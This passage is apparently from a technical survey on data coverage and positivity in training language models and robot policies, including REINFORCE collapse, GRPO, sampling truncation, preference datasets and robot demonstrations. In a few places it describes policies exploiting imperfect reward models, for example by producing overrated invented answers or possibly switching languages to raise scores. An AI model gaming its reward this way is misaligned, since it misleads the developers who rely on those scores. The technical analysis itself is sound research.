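where α is the learning rate. The average reward starts at about 0.5. The logit of the best response therefore rises by about 0.083α in the first step and that of the second-best by about 0.167α. The second-best response gains twice as much because it is twice as common, and this makes it even more common relative to the best one. It absorbs the probability that the worthless responses lose, so the average reward rises throughout this phase, while the probability of the best response ends up below one in ten billion.

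REINFORCE eventually recovers, but with a learning rate of 0.2 it needs at least 57 billion steps to bring the regret below 0.0001 and keep it there. In contrast, 25 samples from the starting model would include the best response with 99% probability. The proof uses exact gradients, which amount to unlimited samples with perfect labels, so more data or a better reward model would not help.

An inequality from earlier convergence proofs shows where the guarantee breaks down:

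regret of π ≤ c · (largest value of π\*(y) / π(y)) · (size of the gradient)

Here π\* is the best policy and c is a constant. The ratio is a concentrability coefficient with the current policy in place of the data distribution. If it is small, a small gradient means that the policy is nearly optimal. If the current policy gives the best response a probability of one in ten billion, the ratio is ten billion, so the gradient can almost vanish while the policy still has room to improve. Positivity holds at every step because a softmax policy never gives a response probability zero, but strict positivity does not hold with a useful lower bound.

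A KL penalty for leaving the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse. To meet the accepted regret, the policy must make the best response at least twice as likely as the second-best, although the starting model makes it half as likely. The penalty allows this only if its strength is at most 3ε/log 4, or about 0.0002 in the example. Such a weak penalty noticeably counteracts the collapse only once the probability of the best response has become exponentially small. A stronger penalty would preserve coverage but keep the policy too close to the starting model to meet the accepted regret.

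The theorem shows that good coverage at the start of training guarantees neither good coverage later nor fast convergence. It doesn't show that REINFORCE typically ends up with a bad policy, because the policy that loses the best response here settles on one that earns only 0.0003 less.

### Resetting the reference policy

Huang and colleagues repair the method by changing the policy to which the KL penalty refers. In each round, the developer makes the latest policy the new reference and then maximizes the reward minus a strong penalty for leaving it. With a penalty of strength 1/η, the exact solution is

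new π(y | x) is proportional to old π(y | x) · exp(η · r(x, y))

This update multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A common response no longer gains faster than a rare one with a higher reward, so the probability of the best response never falls. After t rounds, the regret is at most log(C₀)/(ηt), where C₀ is the starting model's coverage. With C₀ = 6 and η = 1, the regret is below 0.01 after 180 rounds. The resets let the small policy changes from each round add up.

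Real training solves each round only approximately. Huang and colleagues prove that if every new policy is close enough to the exact solution, almost the same bound holds and, on most prompts, the probability of the best responses never falls below half its starting value. The requirement is strict. For a regret of 0.01 with C₀ = 6 and η = 1, training takes 249 rounds, and in each round the KL divergence from the exact solution must stay below about 6 × 10⁻⁹. Developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round.

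For policies and rewards that are linear in known features, the number of gradient steps needed grows at most in proportion to C₀/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors and the scale of the features. At ε = 0.0001, this bound is still larger than the minimum of 57 billion steps that REINFORCE needs. At ε = 0.00001, the bound is about 10¹⁶ steps, while REINFORCE needs more than 10³⁴.

A simulation shows the effect at a more ordinary scale. The second-best response earns 0.8, and the best one starts at a probability of 1/16. With a fixed reference, REINFORCE took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. Resetting the reference every 100 steps, with a stronger penalty, reduced this to 2,911 steps, and resetting it every 10 steps reduced it to 520.

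### Correct answers that a sample misses

With real samples, a policy can also lose good responses because it didn't happen to produce them. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski et al., 2026) studies this problem in GRPO, a popular method for training language models on problems with checkable answers. GRPO samples N answers to each problem, then makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all N are correct or all are wrong, it leaves the policy unchanged.

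Suppose the policy is right with probability μ, and a rare kind of correct solution has probability τ. The chance that a group changes the policy without containing this solution is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that the solution doesn't appear in the group. The other two remove the groups that are all correct or all wrong. When an update on one of the remaining groups makes the sampled correct answers more likely, some of the added probability can come from correct answers outside the sample. The total probability of a correct answer can then rise while the rare solution becomes less likely.

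The table gives this chance for μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.05. It also gives the average results that Plyusov and colleagues measured after training the model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with different group sizes.

| Group size | Chance of missing the rare solution (example) | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 71% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
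| 8 | 66% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 44% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 19% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Very small groups often leave the policy unchanged, and large groups usually include the rare solution, so medium-sized groups do the most damage. Before training, the model solved 10.9% of the problems in one attempt and 70.5% in 256 attempts. Training with groups of eight made it much more reliable, but left it unable to solve some problems that it could previously solve with enough attempts.

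Missed solutions within a group can't fully explain why success over many attempts falls during training. It also fell in a maze task where each problem has only one correct answer, so the policy must have lost the answers to some problems altogether.

Plyusov and colleagues weaken updates on problems that the policy already solves most of the time. They multiply each update by (1 − share of correct answers)^k, usually with k = 0.5, so the factor is 0.35 if seven of eight answers are correct and 0.94 if only one is. With groups of eight answers, success within 256 attempts rose from 64.1% to 70.3%, and success in one attempt rose from 37.3% to 38.6%. Across nine combinations of models and training methods, success within 256 attempts rose by an average of 3.9 percentage points.

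Lowering the learning rate, a simpler change, achieves much of this gain, with 69.2% in 256 attempts and 37.8% in one. A competing method reached 73.8% and 37.7%, respectively. The formula explains well why groups of eight are risky, but the experiments give only modest support to this remedy.

### When on-policy data repair coverage

Kim and colleagues prove that coverage improves from round to round, while Huang and colleagues prove that it can collapse. The theorems are compatible because they concern different ways of updating the policy. In each round, Kim and colleagues fit the policy completely to that round's comparisons, and under their assumptions this fitting problem has a single solution that standard methods can find. Huang and colleagues study REINFORCE, which takes small steps to increase the average reward, and the size of those steps depends on how common each response already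 is.

Huang and colleagues think on-policy DPO with a fixed reference is prone to the same collapse, because it has the same target as REINFORCE with a fixed KL penalty. They don't prove this for DPO, but Kim and colleagues' theorem doesn't usefully rule it out in the bandit example. With a penalty of 0.0002, the target makes the worthless responses less likely by a factor of about e^4,600. Responses drawn from the target then hardly vary in the directions associated with those worthless responses, so the theorem requires an impractically large batch. The guarantee is useful when the target keeps a reasonable spread of responses.

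The two groups also disagree about resets. Kim and colleagues want the policy to match a particular target distribution, and repeated resets move it past that target until it gives only the response with the highest reward. In their chat experiment, a method with resets peaked at a win rate of 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracted the reward already learned rose to 44.1%. Huang and colleagues want the policy to reach the highest reward, so overshooting is not a concern for them.

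That goal is sensible only if the reward is right. Developers often use a fixed reference to stop the policy from exploiting an imperfect reward model. Resets gradually remove this protection, so it makes sense to combine them with new labels. Huang and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSeekMath, a language model for mathematics, did something similar by resetting the reference whenever they retrained the reward model.

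Neither theorem helps much if the starting model almost never gives a good response. The size of the first batch in one theorem and the number of samples in the other both grow in proportion to the starting model's coverage factor. Until a good response appears, on-policy data contain no more evidence about it than the original dataset did.

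## Whether language model data satisfies positivity

Data sampled from a language model seem to satisfy positivity by construction. At each step the model computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A higher temperature T makes the token probabilities more even. An exponential is never zero, so every token has a positive probability. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every finite response has a positive probability.

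*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. At a temperature of 1, their scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 give probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019, so even the denial appears about once in 50 samples.

This argument covers only model-generated text. Developers also train on text that people write, and a softmax fitted to that text gives positive probability even to strings that nobody would write. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) derives an extra condition for concluding that a token's true probability is above zero: no distribution that excludes the token could have led to the same model output.

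### Sampling settings that create zeros

Developers often don't sample from the full softmax. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods set the probability of every other token to exactly zero and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep. In the support example, a top-p of 0.95 keeps the first three tokens, whose probabilities add up to 0.981, and rules out the denial. This is a structural violation of positivity, so recording more conversations won't fix it.

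Truncation excludes more of the full distribution as responses get longer. If it removes 1% of the probability at each position, a 200-token response drawn from the full softmax has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of containing none of the removed tokens. The other 87% of the time, the response has probability zero under truncated sampling.

Developers can avoid these zeros by turning truncation off, as *Stale but Stable* (2026) does in its experiments. They can also apply the same truncation to the policy during training, which keeps the policy consistent with its data but adds no data on the removed tokens.

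*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveys training software, along with 123 technical reports and public recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclose their training sampler, seven leave a mismatch between the sampler and the policy uncorrected. The training framework ROLL, for example, samples with a top-p of 0.7 and a top-k of 50. Reweighting the samples is a poor remedy because it left 98% of the resulting drift in the policy's entropy after one update and made the drift seven times larger over four updates.

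### Probabilities too small to matter

Even without truncation, a token can have a positive probability that is too small for it to be sampled in practice. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) measured how models begin their answers to school mathematics problems. The instruction-tuned model Gemma4-31B-it gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and its 20th most likely about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷. A developer would need about three million samples to see the latter once. Yet when the experimenters forced the model to begin with it, the model solved nearly as many problems as usual. In the base model, before instruction tuning, accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely first token to 55% with the 20th most likely.

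*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's practical support as the correct solutions the model reaches within a stated number of samples. The paper finds that reinforcement learning with checkable answers shrinks this support more than it expands it.

Whole responses are far rarer than single tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 100 positions, a prompt has 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses. Their probabilities can't add up to more than one, so at least one response has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ or less, and the floor c in strict positivity can't be higher than that. To guarantee a regret below 0.1 with the earlier bound of 2ε/c, a developer would need an average reward error below 5 × 10⁻⁵⁰². A million comparisons contain at most two million different responses, even if they all concern the same prompt.

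Most of these strings are gibberish, and positivity only has to hold for the relevant ones. But if just one string in 10⁴⁰⁰ is readable, 10¹⁰⁰ readable responses remain. Excluding gibberish is also risky, because a policy that maximizes a learned reward may produce gibberish that the reward model overrates.

### Prompts, chats and agents

The softmax argument concerns only D(y | x), the probability of a response given its prompt. Users and contractors write the prompts, and no formula guarantees that every kind of prompt has a positive probability. If the data contains no prompts about medicine doses for infants, sampling more responses to the existing prompts won't add any.

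A single-turn chat is an unusually simple environment once the prompt is fixed. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state plus that token. This transition is deterministic and known, so nobody has to estimate it from data. If sampling is untruncated, every partial answer to a covered prompt also has positive probability.

An agent that uses tools loses this advantage. Its output becomes an action, such as a database query, whose result also depends on the current condition of the environment. Hydari and Iqbal list live databases, web pages, files, clocks and human replies among the things that can change between runs. Suppose the support agent's logs come from a test system in which the refund tool always works. In deployment, the tool pays the customer but then times out, and the agent has to decide whether to send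 the refund again. The softmax gives both choices a positive probability in that state, but the state has probability zero in the test system, so collecting more logs there won't produce it.

Longer chats are an intermediate case. The user's next message is part of the environment, and it may depend on an answer that no model in the dataset gave.

### Overlap with many features

Strict positivity is harder to satisfy for long prompts because they have many features. D'Amour and colleagues prove their result for two treatments and patients with p recorded characteristics. For a chatbot, the treatments could be answering or refusing a request, and the characteristics could be features of the prompt. Strict positivity then means that an answer and a refusal each have a probability of at least η, given all the features together.

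Suppose half of the responses in a dataset are refusals, and prompts have 10,000 independent yes-or-no features. Each feature is present in 52.5% of refused prompts and 47.5% of answered ones, so a single feature barely helps predict the response. But refused prompts have 5,250 of the features on average and answered prompts 4,750, with a standard deviation of about 50. A rule that predicts a refusal whenever more than 5,000 features are present is wrong only about three times in ten million. D'Amour and colleagues show that under strict overlap no rule can be right more often than 1 − η. Strict overlap with η = 0.01 would require every rule to be wrong at least 1% of the time, so this dataset violates it.

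Their main theorem limits how much the two groups can differ. For groups of equal size, it implies

average gap in feature means ≤ s · √((1 − b)(1/b − 1)) / √p, with b = η / (1 − η)

where s is the largest standard deviation of the features in any direction, taken from the group where it is smaller. For independent yes-or-no features and η = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 4.9/√p. That allows an average gap of 0.49 with 100 features, 0.049 with 10,000 and 0.0049 with a million. As features multiply, refused and answered prompts must become nearly identical on average. A good chatbot works against this condition, because it refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones as consistently as it can.

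The theorem allows strict overlap with many features in two cases. In the first, the features are strongly correlated, as words in a text often are, so s can grow along with √p and the limit stays loose. In the second, the choice of response depends only on a simple summary of the prompt, such as a danger score. Strict overlap then holds however many other features the prompt has, provided both responses remain possible at every value of that summary.

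### Irrelevant words

*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) studies the second solution in medical notes. A note may contain facts that affect both the choice of treatment and the outcome, but most of its words are irrelevant. If patients with some relevant condition always get the same treatment, positivity fails and no amount of data reveals the effect of the alternative. If both treatments are possible for every relevant condition but the analyst conditions on the whole note, the *estimated* treatment probabilities can still be close to 0 or 1. The data still determine the effect, but the estimates become unstable.

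Zhang and Cai show this with a simulation in which one hidden variable determines the treatment probability and positivity holds by design. They replace that variable with many sparse indicators of it, like words in a text. The treated and untreated groups then appear to separate, and as the number of indicators grows, more of the estimated treatment probabilities fall below 0.03 or above 0.97.

The proposed remedy is to keep only the words that matter. This can go wrong if it discards a relevant fact. The accompanying statistical test can reveal such a mistake but can't rule one out.

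The distinction also makes the 10⁵⁰⁰ responses less of a problem, since many of them differ only in wording that doesn't affect their quality. It might be enough to cover each kind of response. But somebody has to decide which differences are irrelevant, and even a small one can matter, as when a changed digit in a medical answer makes the dose fatal.

### The coverage profile

Language models improve with training even though their data lack nearly all possible responses, so successful training can't depend on covering everything. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a weaker measure, the coverage profile:

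Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N, when y is drawn from π

Here π is a distribution that contains good responses, and π̂ is the trained model. The profile is the share of responses drawn from π that are at least N times less likely under π̂ than under π, so lower values are better. The concentrability coefficient depends only on the largest ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π̂.

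| Response | Probability under π | Probability under π̂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 100 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0 | infinite |

The model assigns the rest of its probability to other responses. The third response makes both the concentrability coefficient and the KL divergence infinite. The coverage profile is 0.10 at N = 10 and 0.01 at N = 1,000.

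These values predict how well best-of-N sampling works, in which a developer draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and Cov_M is at most one half. With at least 2M · log(1/ε) draws, the kept response's average reward falls short of π's by at most Cov_M + ε. In the example, with ε = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.11 after 93 draws and at most 0.02 after about 9,200. Good coverage is also necessary in the worst case, because for every N, some reward function makes best-of-N fall short by at least half of Cov_2N.

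Developers usually track cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which equals the KL divergence from the data plus a constant. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π̂), so a few responses with extreme ratios can dominate it. It bounds the coverage profile, with Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e), but this bound can greatly overestimate the number of samples needed. The bound gives an estimate of about exp(KL/ε) samples for a shortfall of ε, which is 22,000 samples for a KL divergence of 1 and a shortfall of 0.1. KL divergence adds up over tokens, so a response ten times as long might have a KL divergence of 10, which would raise the estimate to about 10⁴³.

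### Why coverage improves faster than cross-entropy

Suppose a prompt has two answers, one of which has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and a developer fits a model to their frequencies in 10,000 samples. There is a 90% chance that the rare answer never appears. If it doesn't, the fitted model gives it probability zero and the KL divergence is infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.00001 for every N.

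The main theorem of Chen and colleagues generalizes this example. It concerns the model with the highest likelihood on n training examples, chosen from a class that contains the true data distribution. Let G(a) be the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class to within a in log-probability. For N of at least 8 and any a > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ and apart from a constant factor,

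Cov_N ≤ (1 / log N) · [log G(a) / n + a] + [log G(c · log N) + log(1/δ)] / n

where c is a fixed constant. The first term measures how hard it is to learn the distribution in fine detail, and it shrinks as N grows. The second covers responses too rare to learn from n examples. It counts models only at a coarse resolution, because an error in log-probability matters here only if it is comparable to log N.

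Neither term contains the response length explicitly. For a simple class of models based on d known features, the bound is about d/n up to logarithmic factors, and length appears only in those factors. In such a class, the KL divergence can grow in proportion to length even with one feature.

The proof uses the fact that a model's likelihood falls sharply when it gives observed responses far too little probability. Suppose some responses, making up 5% of the data, are each at least 1,000 times less likely under the model than under the true distribution. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, about 500 will be such responses. Each lowers the model's log-likelihood by at least log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 relative to the true distribution, for a total of at least about 3,450. The model can't make up that much on the other examples, because it would have to predict them much better than the distribution that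 generated them, so maximum likelihood won't select it.

Real training only approximates maximum likelihood. Chen and colleagues prove that plain stochastic gradient descent, with one pass over the data, can produce worse coverage for longer responses, and that rescaling the gradients removes this dependence on length.

They tested the idea on small transformers that had to find paths through layered graphs. In one experiment, 90% of the graphs followed one rule for choosing among four valid paths and 10% followed the opposite rule, and the model could not tell the two kinds apart. KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage first improved and then got worse as the model fitted the common kind better and the rare kind worse. For large N, the coverage profile predicted success within N attempts better than KL divergence did.

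In another experiment, the paths had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate steps, and 5% of the graphs followed a rule too hard to learn. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the path length, while the coverage profile stayed the same. Chen and colleagues designed both tasks to make the two measures differ, so the results don't show how often they differ in large language models. This is hard to check because the coverage profile depends on the probabilities of the data distribution, which are unknown.

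### Good responses and bad ones

The coverage profile measures coverage of good responses, but a safety guarantee also requires information about bad ones. Bad responses are not a problem for best-of-N with the true reward, because the true reward ranks them below good ones. A learned reward may rank some bad responses above good ones.

In the earlier example about the South African president, the samples cover the correct answer very well, and only 1% of them are the invented life story that the reward model overrates. But if we draw 460 samples and keep the one the reward model scores highest, we get an invented story 99% of the time.

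To prevent this, the reward model must be accurate on the bad responses that a search can find. Successful safety training makes the ratings this requires harder to collect, because once a model rarely produces harmful responses, raters see few of them to mark down.

### What preference datasets contain

Preference datasets typically contain very few responses to each prompt. The MultiPref figures below come from *ResponseRank* (2025), and the figures for the two Chinese datasets come from *TaP* (2025).

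| Dataset | Samples | Prompts | Samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 5,323 | 2.0 |
| Huozi-RLHF | 16,918 | 3,725 | 4.5 |
| Chinese-DPO-Pairs | 10,735 | 10,717 | 1.0 |

Each MultiPref sample compares two responses, so the average prompt has at most four. Larger datasets mostly add prompts and sources rather than more responses per prompt. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained reward models on 26 million of them.

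Safety data can be scarce too. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the parts of the RLHFlow data mixture, which total about 796,000 samples. PKU-SafeRLHF, the part with expert safety comparisons, supplies 3.4% of them, while UltraFeedback, which has labels from GPT-4, supplies 43%.

Some datasets are designed to be more varied. PRISM, the source of the question about the president, has feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on 21 models, according to Liu and colleagues. A set of about 140,000 votes from the public site Chatbot Arena includes 126 languages. *mR3* (2025) reports that 52% of the set is in English, 10% in Polish, 7% in Russian and 5% in Chinese. The remaining 26% is spread across 122 languages, with an average of about 300 votes each.

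### Scores in rarer languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested four reward models and four language models acting as judges on the same prompts and responses in 23 languages. Professional translators prepared the non-English versions. Most evaluators usually picked the better of two responses in every language, but they gave higher scores to the same content in languages with less text on the web.

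The difference matters when a developer accepts every response above a fixed score. The reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B ranked 93% of the safety pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But with one threshold for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One question was why free speech leads to hate speech. In both languages, the model ranked the response that challenged this premise above the one that agreed with it. But the response that agreed scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

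Comparisons don't determine the level of the rewards for each prompt, so they can't put scores in two languages on the common scale that a single threshold requires. Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy might also learn to raise its reward by switching languages, but their main experiment doesn't test this because they translated the prompts along with the responses. The experiment also doesn't prove that missing preference data caused the shift, because they measured how common each language is on the web, not in the reward models' training data.

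Newer reward models do better at ranking. *CroCo* (2026) finds that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the models trained on the 26 million pairs, beats earlier baselines on translated comparisons. But this kind of benchmark can't detect a shift that raises both responses' scores equally.

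## Whether robot data satisfies positivity

Joint angles and the position of a cup on a table vary continuously, whereas a language model picks each token from a finite list. If an experimenter puts the cup down at random on a 30 by 30 cm square, the probability that its centre lands on any exact point is zero. The condition D(s, a) > 0 therefore fails for every state-action pair, however varied the recordings are, so positivity has to be stated for densities or regions.

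### From points to regions

A density is a probability per unit of area or volume. A uniformly placed cup has a density of 1/900 per square centimetre everywhere on the square. The concentrability coefficient becomes the largest ratio of the policy's density to the data's density. If the cup in deployment is placed uniformly within one particular square centimetre, the density there is 1 and the ratio is 900. If it always stands on exactly the same point, the ratio is infinite, even though the recordings contain cups all around that point. A policy that always picks one exact action in each state causes the same problem. A finite coefficient therefore needs a lower bound on the data's density and an upper bound on the policy's density.

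We can instead divide the space into regions and require a positive probability for each, but then whether the data satisfies positivity depends on how large the regions are. In *MOVE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded ten demonstrations of a simulated robot picking up an object at each of nine points on a table. If we divide the table into nine regions with one point in each, every region has a probability of 1/9, so the data satisfies positivity. But the trained policy had a success rate of 29.5% across the table, because it failed at most positions away from the nine points. A policy trained on ninety demonstrations spread evenly over the table had a success rate of 66%.

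Adding normally distributed noise to the robot's movements gives every displacement a positive density by construction, just as the softmax gives every token a positive probability. But with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the density at 10 cm is e⁻⁵⁰ times its peak, or about 2 × 10⁻²². The noise also doesn't vary where people put the cup or the camera.

The number of regions grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In some of the experiments below, each command to a two-armed robot consists of 14 numbers. Dividing each number's range into ten parts gives 10¹⁴ regions, while six hours of recording at 60 frames per second contain about 1.3 million frames. Nearly all regions are empty, so whether the data satisfies positivity depends on which regions are relevant.

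### What competent operators leave out

Most of the empty regions are harmless, since no sensible movement passes through them. Missing failures and recoveries can cause harm, because a trained policy makes mistakes that its teachers didn't. Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* that people who demonstrate a task mostly do it competently. Some mistakes are recorded, but which ones depends on the difficulties that happen to come up, and collecting more demonstrations doesn't directly widen the range of mistakes.

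Suppose an operator drops one object in 500 and the trained policy drops one in 20. The policy then reaches the state "object dropped" 25 times as often as the operator did. A thousand recorded placements would contain about two recoveries from a drop, but if the policy packs ten objects per run, 40% of its runs would include at least one drop.

Developers can make this worse by throwing away failed attempts. *ComManip* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, keeps only successful demonstrations, which is common practice in imitation learning. This filter causes a structural violation of positivity, because a failure from which nobody recovered has probability zero in the dataset, however often it happened during data collection.

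The recordings cover the operator's own policy perfectly, but covering one good policy provides little assurance here. Most of the policies in these experiments learn by imitation, without a pessimistic penalty for leaving the data, so when a slip takes one outside the recorded data, the recordings don't determine what it does next.

### Recordings with deliberate disturbances

Kshitiz and colleagues tried to fill this gap. While an operator packs groceries by remote control, an adversary moves a packed item back to the table, blocks a placement or changes the goal. The adversary is a second person in the real experiments and a program in simulation. The operator carries on from the disturbed state without a reset, so the recording includes the disturbance, the recovery and further progress.

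To compare datasets, Kshitiz and colleagues divide recordings into segments in which the robot handles one object. They reduce the start and end of each segment to an abstract state, such as "cracker box in the large tray". *Connected behavioral coverage* is the number of distinct transitions between these states in a given number of recorded hours:

coverage = number of distinct pairs (u, v) with u ≠ v, where some segment starts in u and ends in v

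In simulation, the cracker box can be on the table or in one of three trays, which allows 12 transitions between states. Both datasets contain all four states. The standard demonstrations include three of the transitions, and the disturbed recordings include seven but still lack the other five.

| Task | Demonstrations, standard / disturbed | Distinct transitions, standard / disturbed |
|---|---|---|
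| Simulated packing | 288 / 200 | 54 / 85 |
| Real packing | 312 / 156 | 72 / 125 |
| Taking LEGO structures apart | 103 / 54 | 15 / 19 |

The transition counts are for equal recording time. In real packing, 82 states occur in both datasets. Among those states alone, the counts are 72 and 121, so almost all the extra transitions connect states that the standard data also contain. Checking only which states occur in the data would have missed most of the difference.

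The measure is coarse. It leaves out how the object lies, what else is in the tray and how the robot grasps. It also counts a transition with one demonstration the same as one with a hundred. Because it only counts regions with some data, it is closer to a measure of positivity than of strict positivity.

The experimenters then trained the same pretrained robot model, π0.5, on each dataset. Over 20 simulated packing tasks with 50 trials each, the success rate was 54.7% with standard demonstrations and 69.7% with disturbed ones. On the 12 tasks held out from training, the rates were 62.7% and 79.2%. The difference was larger on real robots. Across five tasks with 20 trials each, the policies succeeded in 19 of 100 trials with standard demonstrations and 60 of 100 with disturbed ones.

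A wider range of actions didn't have the same effect. A method that learns from standard demonstrations but varies the policy's actions more where the demonstrators' actions are uncertain reached only 64.0% on the held-out tasks. Good planning wasn't enough either. The general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra, controlling the arms directly, usually identified the right LEGO brick to remove next but finished the task in one of nine runs, which took 88 minutes.

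Broader data can lower success when data are scarce. With 39 minutes of recordings, the success rate on held-out tasks was 16.5% with standard demonstrations and 6.0% with disturbed ones. With twice as much data, disturbed demonstrations did better, at 43.2% compared with 26.8%. The policy also needs enough context to use the recoveries. On long held-out tasks, success with disturbed data rose from 41.6% to 57.6% when the policy's input included its last two seconds of actions as well as the current situation. Adding this history raised success with standard data by only about four points.

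This is good evidence that recovery data help, but weaker evidence that they help because of the number of transitions. Each simulated policy comes from a single training run, and the disturbed recordings differ from the standard ones in more than transition count. For example, they are longer.

The main limitation for safety is that the operator must be able to undo every disturbance. An adversary could push the delivery robot back to cell 1 or turn it to face the wall, but not push it down the stairs. The data therefore contain more recoveries, but irreversible transitions stay as rare as before.

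### Objects in new places

Many experiments vary the positions of objects, which are easy to measure. Wang and colleagues trained policies on 20,000 time steps of a simulated pick-and-place task while letting more and more things vary:

| What varies | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Position of the object | 67.5% |
| Also the position of the target | 44.7% |
| Also the camera's viewpoint | 31.7% |

Training and test configurations come from the same distribution, so every starting configuration in the tests has positive density in the data. The failures are due to thin sampling. Dividing each dimension into ten gives the three settings 100, 100,000 and a million regions. Wang and colleagues call the decline exponential, but three settings are too few to establish that. The decline is much slower than the growth in regions, so the policies must be generalizing considerably across regions.

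Their remedy is to keep the objects moving while the operator demonstrates, so that one recording contains many configurations. In the experiment with nine grasping points, this raised success across the table from 29.5% to 80.8% with the same total recording time. The grasps still happened at only nine points, but the new data added approaches through the space between them.

Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, asked whether a robot's own practice can replace demonstrations. They trained π0.5 on a single demonstration of each of ten simulated tasks, which gave an average success rate of 33.5%. Reinforcement learning on the policy's own attempts then raised it to 91.2%, about as good as a policy trained on 50 human demonstrations. The two came apart when the experimenters moved the objects on three of the tasks:

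| Objects moved by up to | One demonstration | One demonstration and practice | 50 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 10.4% | 63.6% | 79.3% |
| 10 cm | 6.4% | 35.6% | 63.3% |
| 20 cm | 2.2% | 14.2% | 24.7% |

The averages combine tasks with opposite results. When the robot put a bowl in a drawer, the practised policy did better at every distance, for example 70.0% against 45.3% at 10 cm. On the other two tasks, the practised policy averaged about 18% at that distance, against 72% for the policy with 50 demonstrations.

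A control experiment by Kowshik and colleagues makes coverage a plausible explanation. They trained the original model on 50 successful runs of the practised policy. The resulting policy was even less robust to moved objects than the practised one, so neither the number of successful trajectories nor the type of network explains the gap. The human demonstrations cover a wider range of states, but people also move differently from a trained policy, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

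Practice can widen the range if the starting positions vary. On the two weaker tasks, the experimenters continued training with objects moved by up to 5 cm, then 10 cm, then 20 cm, increasing the limit each time success passed 60%. Success at 10 cm rose from 18.3% to 52.0% without further demonstrations. But the policy that had practised without this extra training failed every time on all five tasks tested when two objects swapped places.

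Chawla and Shome (2026), in *RE4*, looked for the worst cases by picking the 75 starting states farthest from any demonstration for each task. They compared a diffusion policy, a common imitation method that generates movements by gradually removing noise, with RE4, which finds a similar demonstration, shifts it to where the object is now, plans a path to the start of the shifted demonstration and replays it.

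| Task | Diffusion policy, ordinary starts | Diffusion policy, farthest starts | RE4, ordinary starts | RE4, farthest starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84% | 12% | 97% | 97% |
| Threading | 75% | 59% | 83% | 72% |
| Can | 97% | 92% | 98% | 85% |

An average over ordinary starts can thus hide a near-total failure at the edge of the data, as in Square, where the robot fits a square nut over a peg. On Can, though, the diffusion policy did almost as well at the edge. RE4's result on Square also shows that distance from the data depends on the coordinates. A nut in an unfamiliar place is far from every demonstration in coordinates centered on the table, but close to many in coordinates centered on the nut. Object-centered coordinates help only if the object's position captures what matters for the task and the robot can estimate it. With a simpler position estimator, RE4 succeeded from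 63% of the farthest Square starts.

### Fewer places, more demonstrations

ComManip's results favour concentrating demonstrations, unlike the results so far, which favour spreading them out. On a fixed budget, Lai and colleagues either concentrated the demonstrations in a small area where the robot sees and reaches well or spread them over the whole table. Averaged over three simulated tasks, the policy trained on concentrated demonstrations succeeded in 77.2% of trials in that small area, while the policy trained on spread-out demonstrations succeeded in 12.7% of trials across the table.

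These figures come from different tests, and the small area is the easier one. A more informative comparison uses a mobile base. When the target is elsewhere, the robot drives along the table until the target appears in the camera image where it did in training, then runs the concentrated policy. This method had a 71.6% success rate across the whole table. On two real tasks with 30 trials each, it raised the success rate from 10.0% to 73.3% and from 6.7% to 56.7%.

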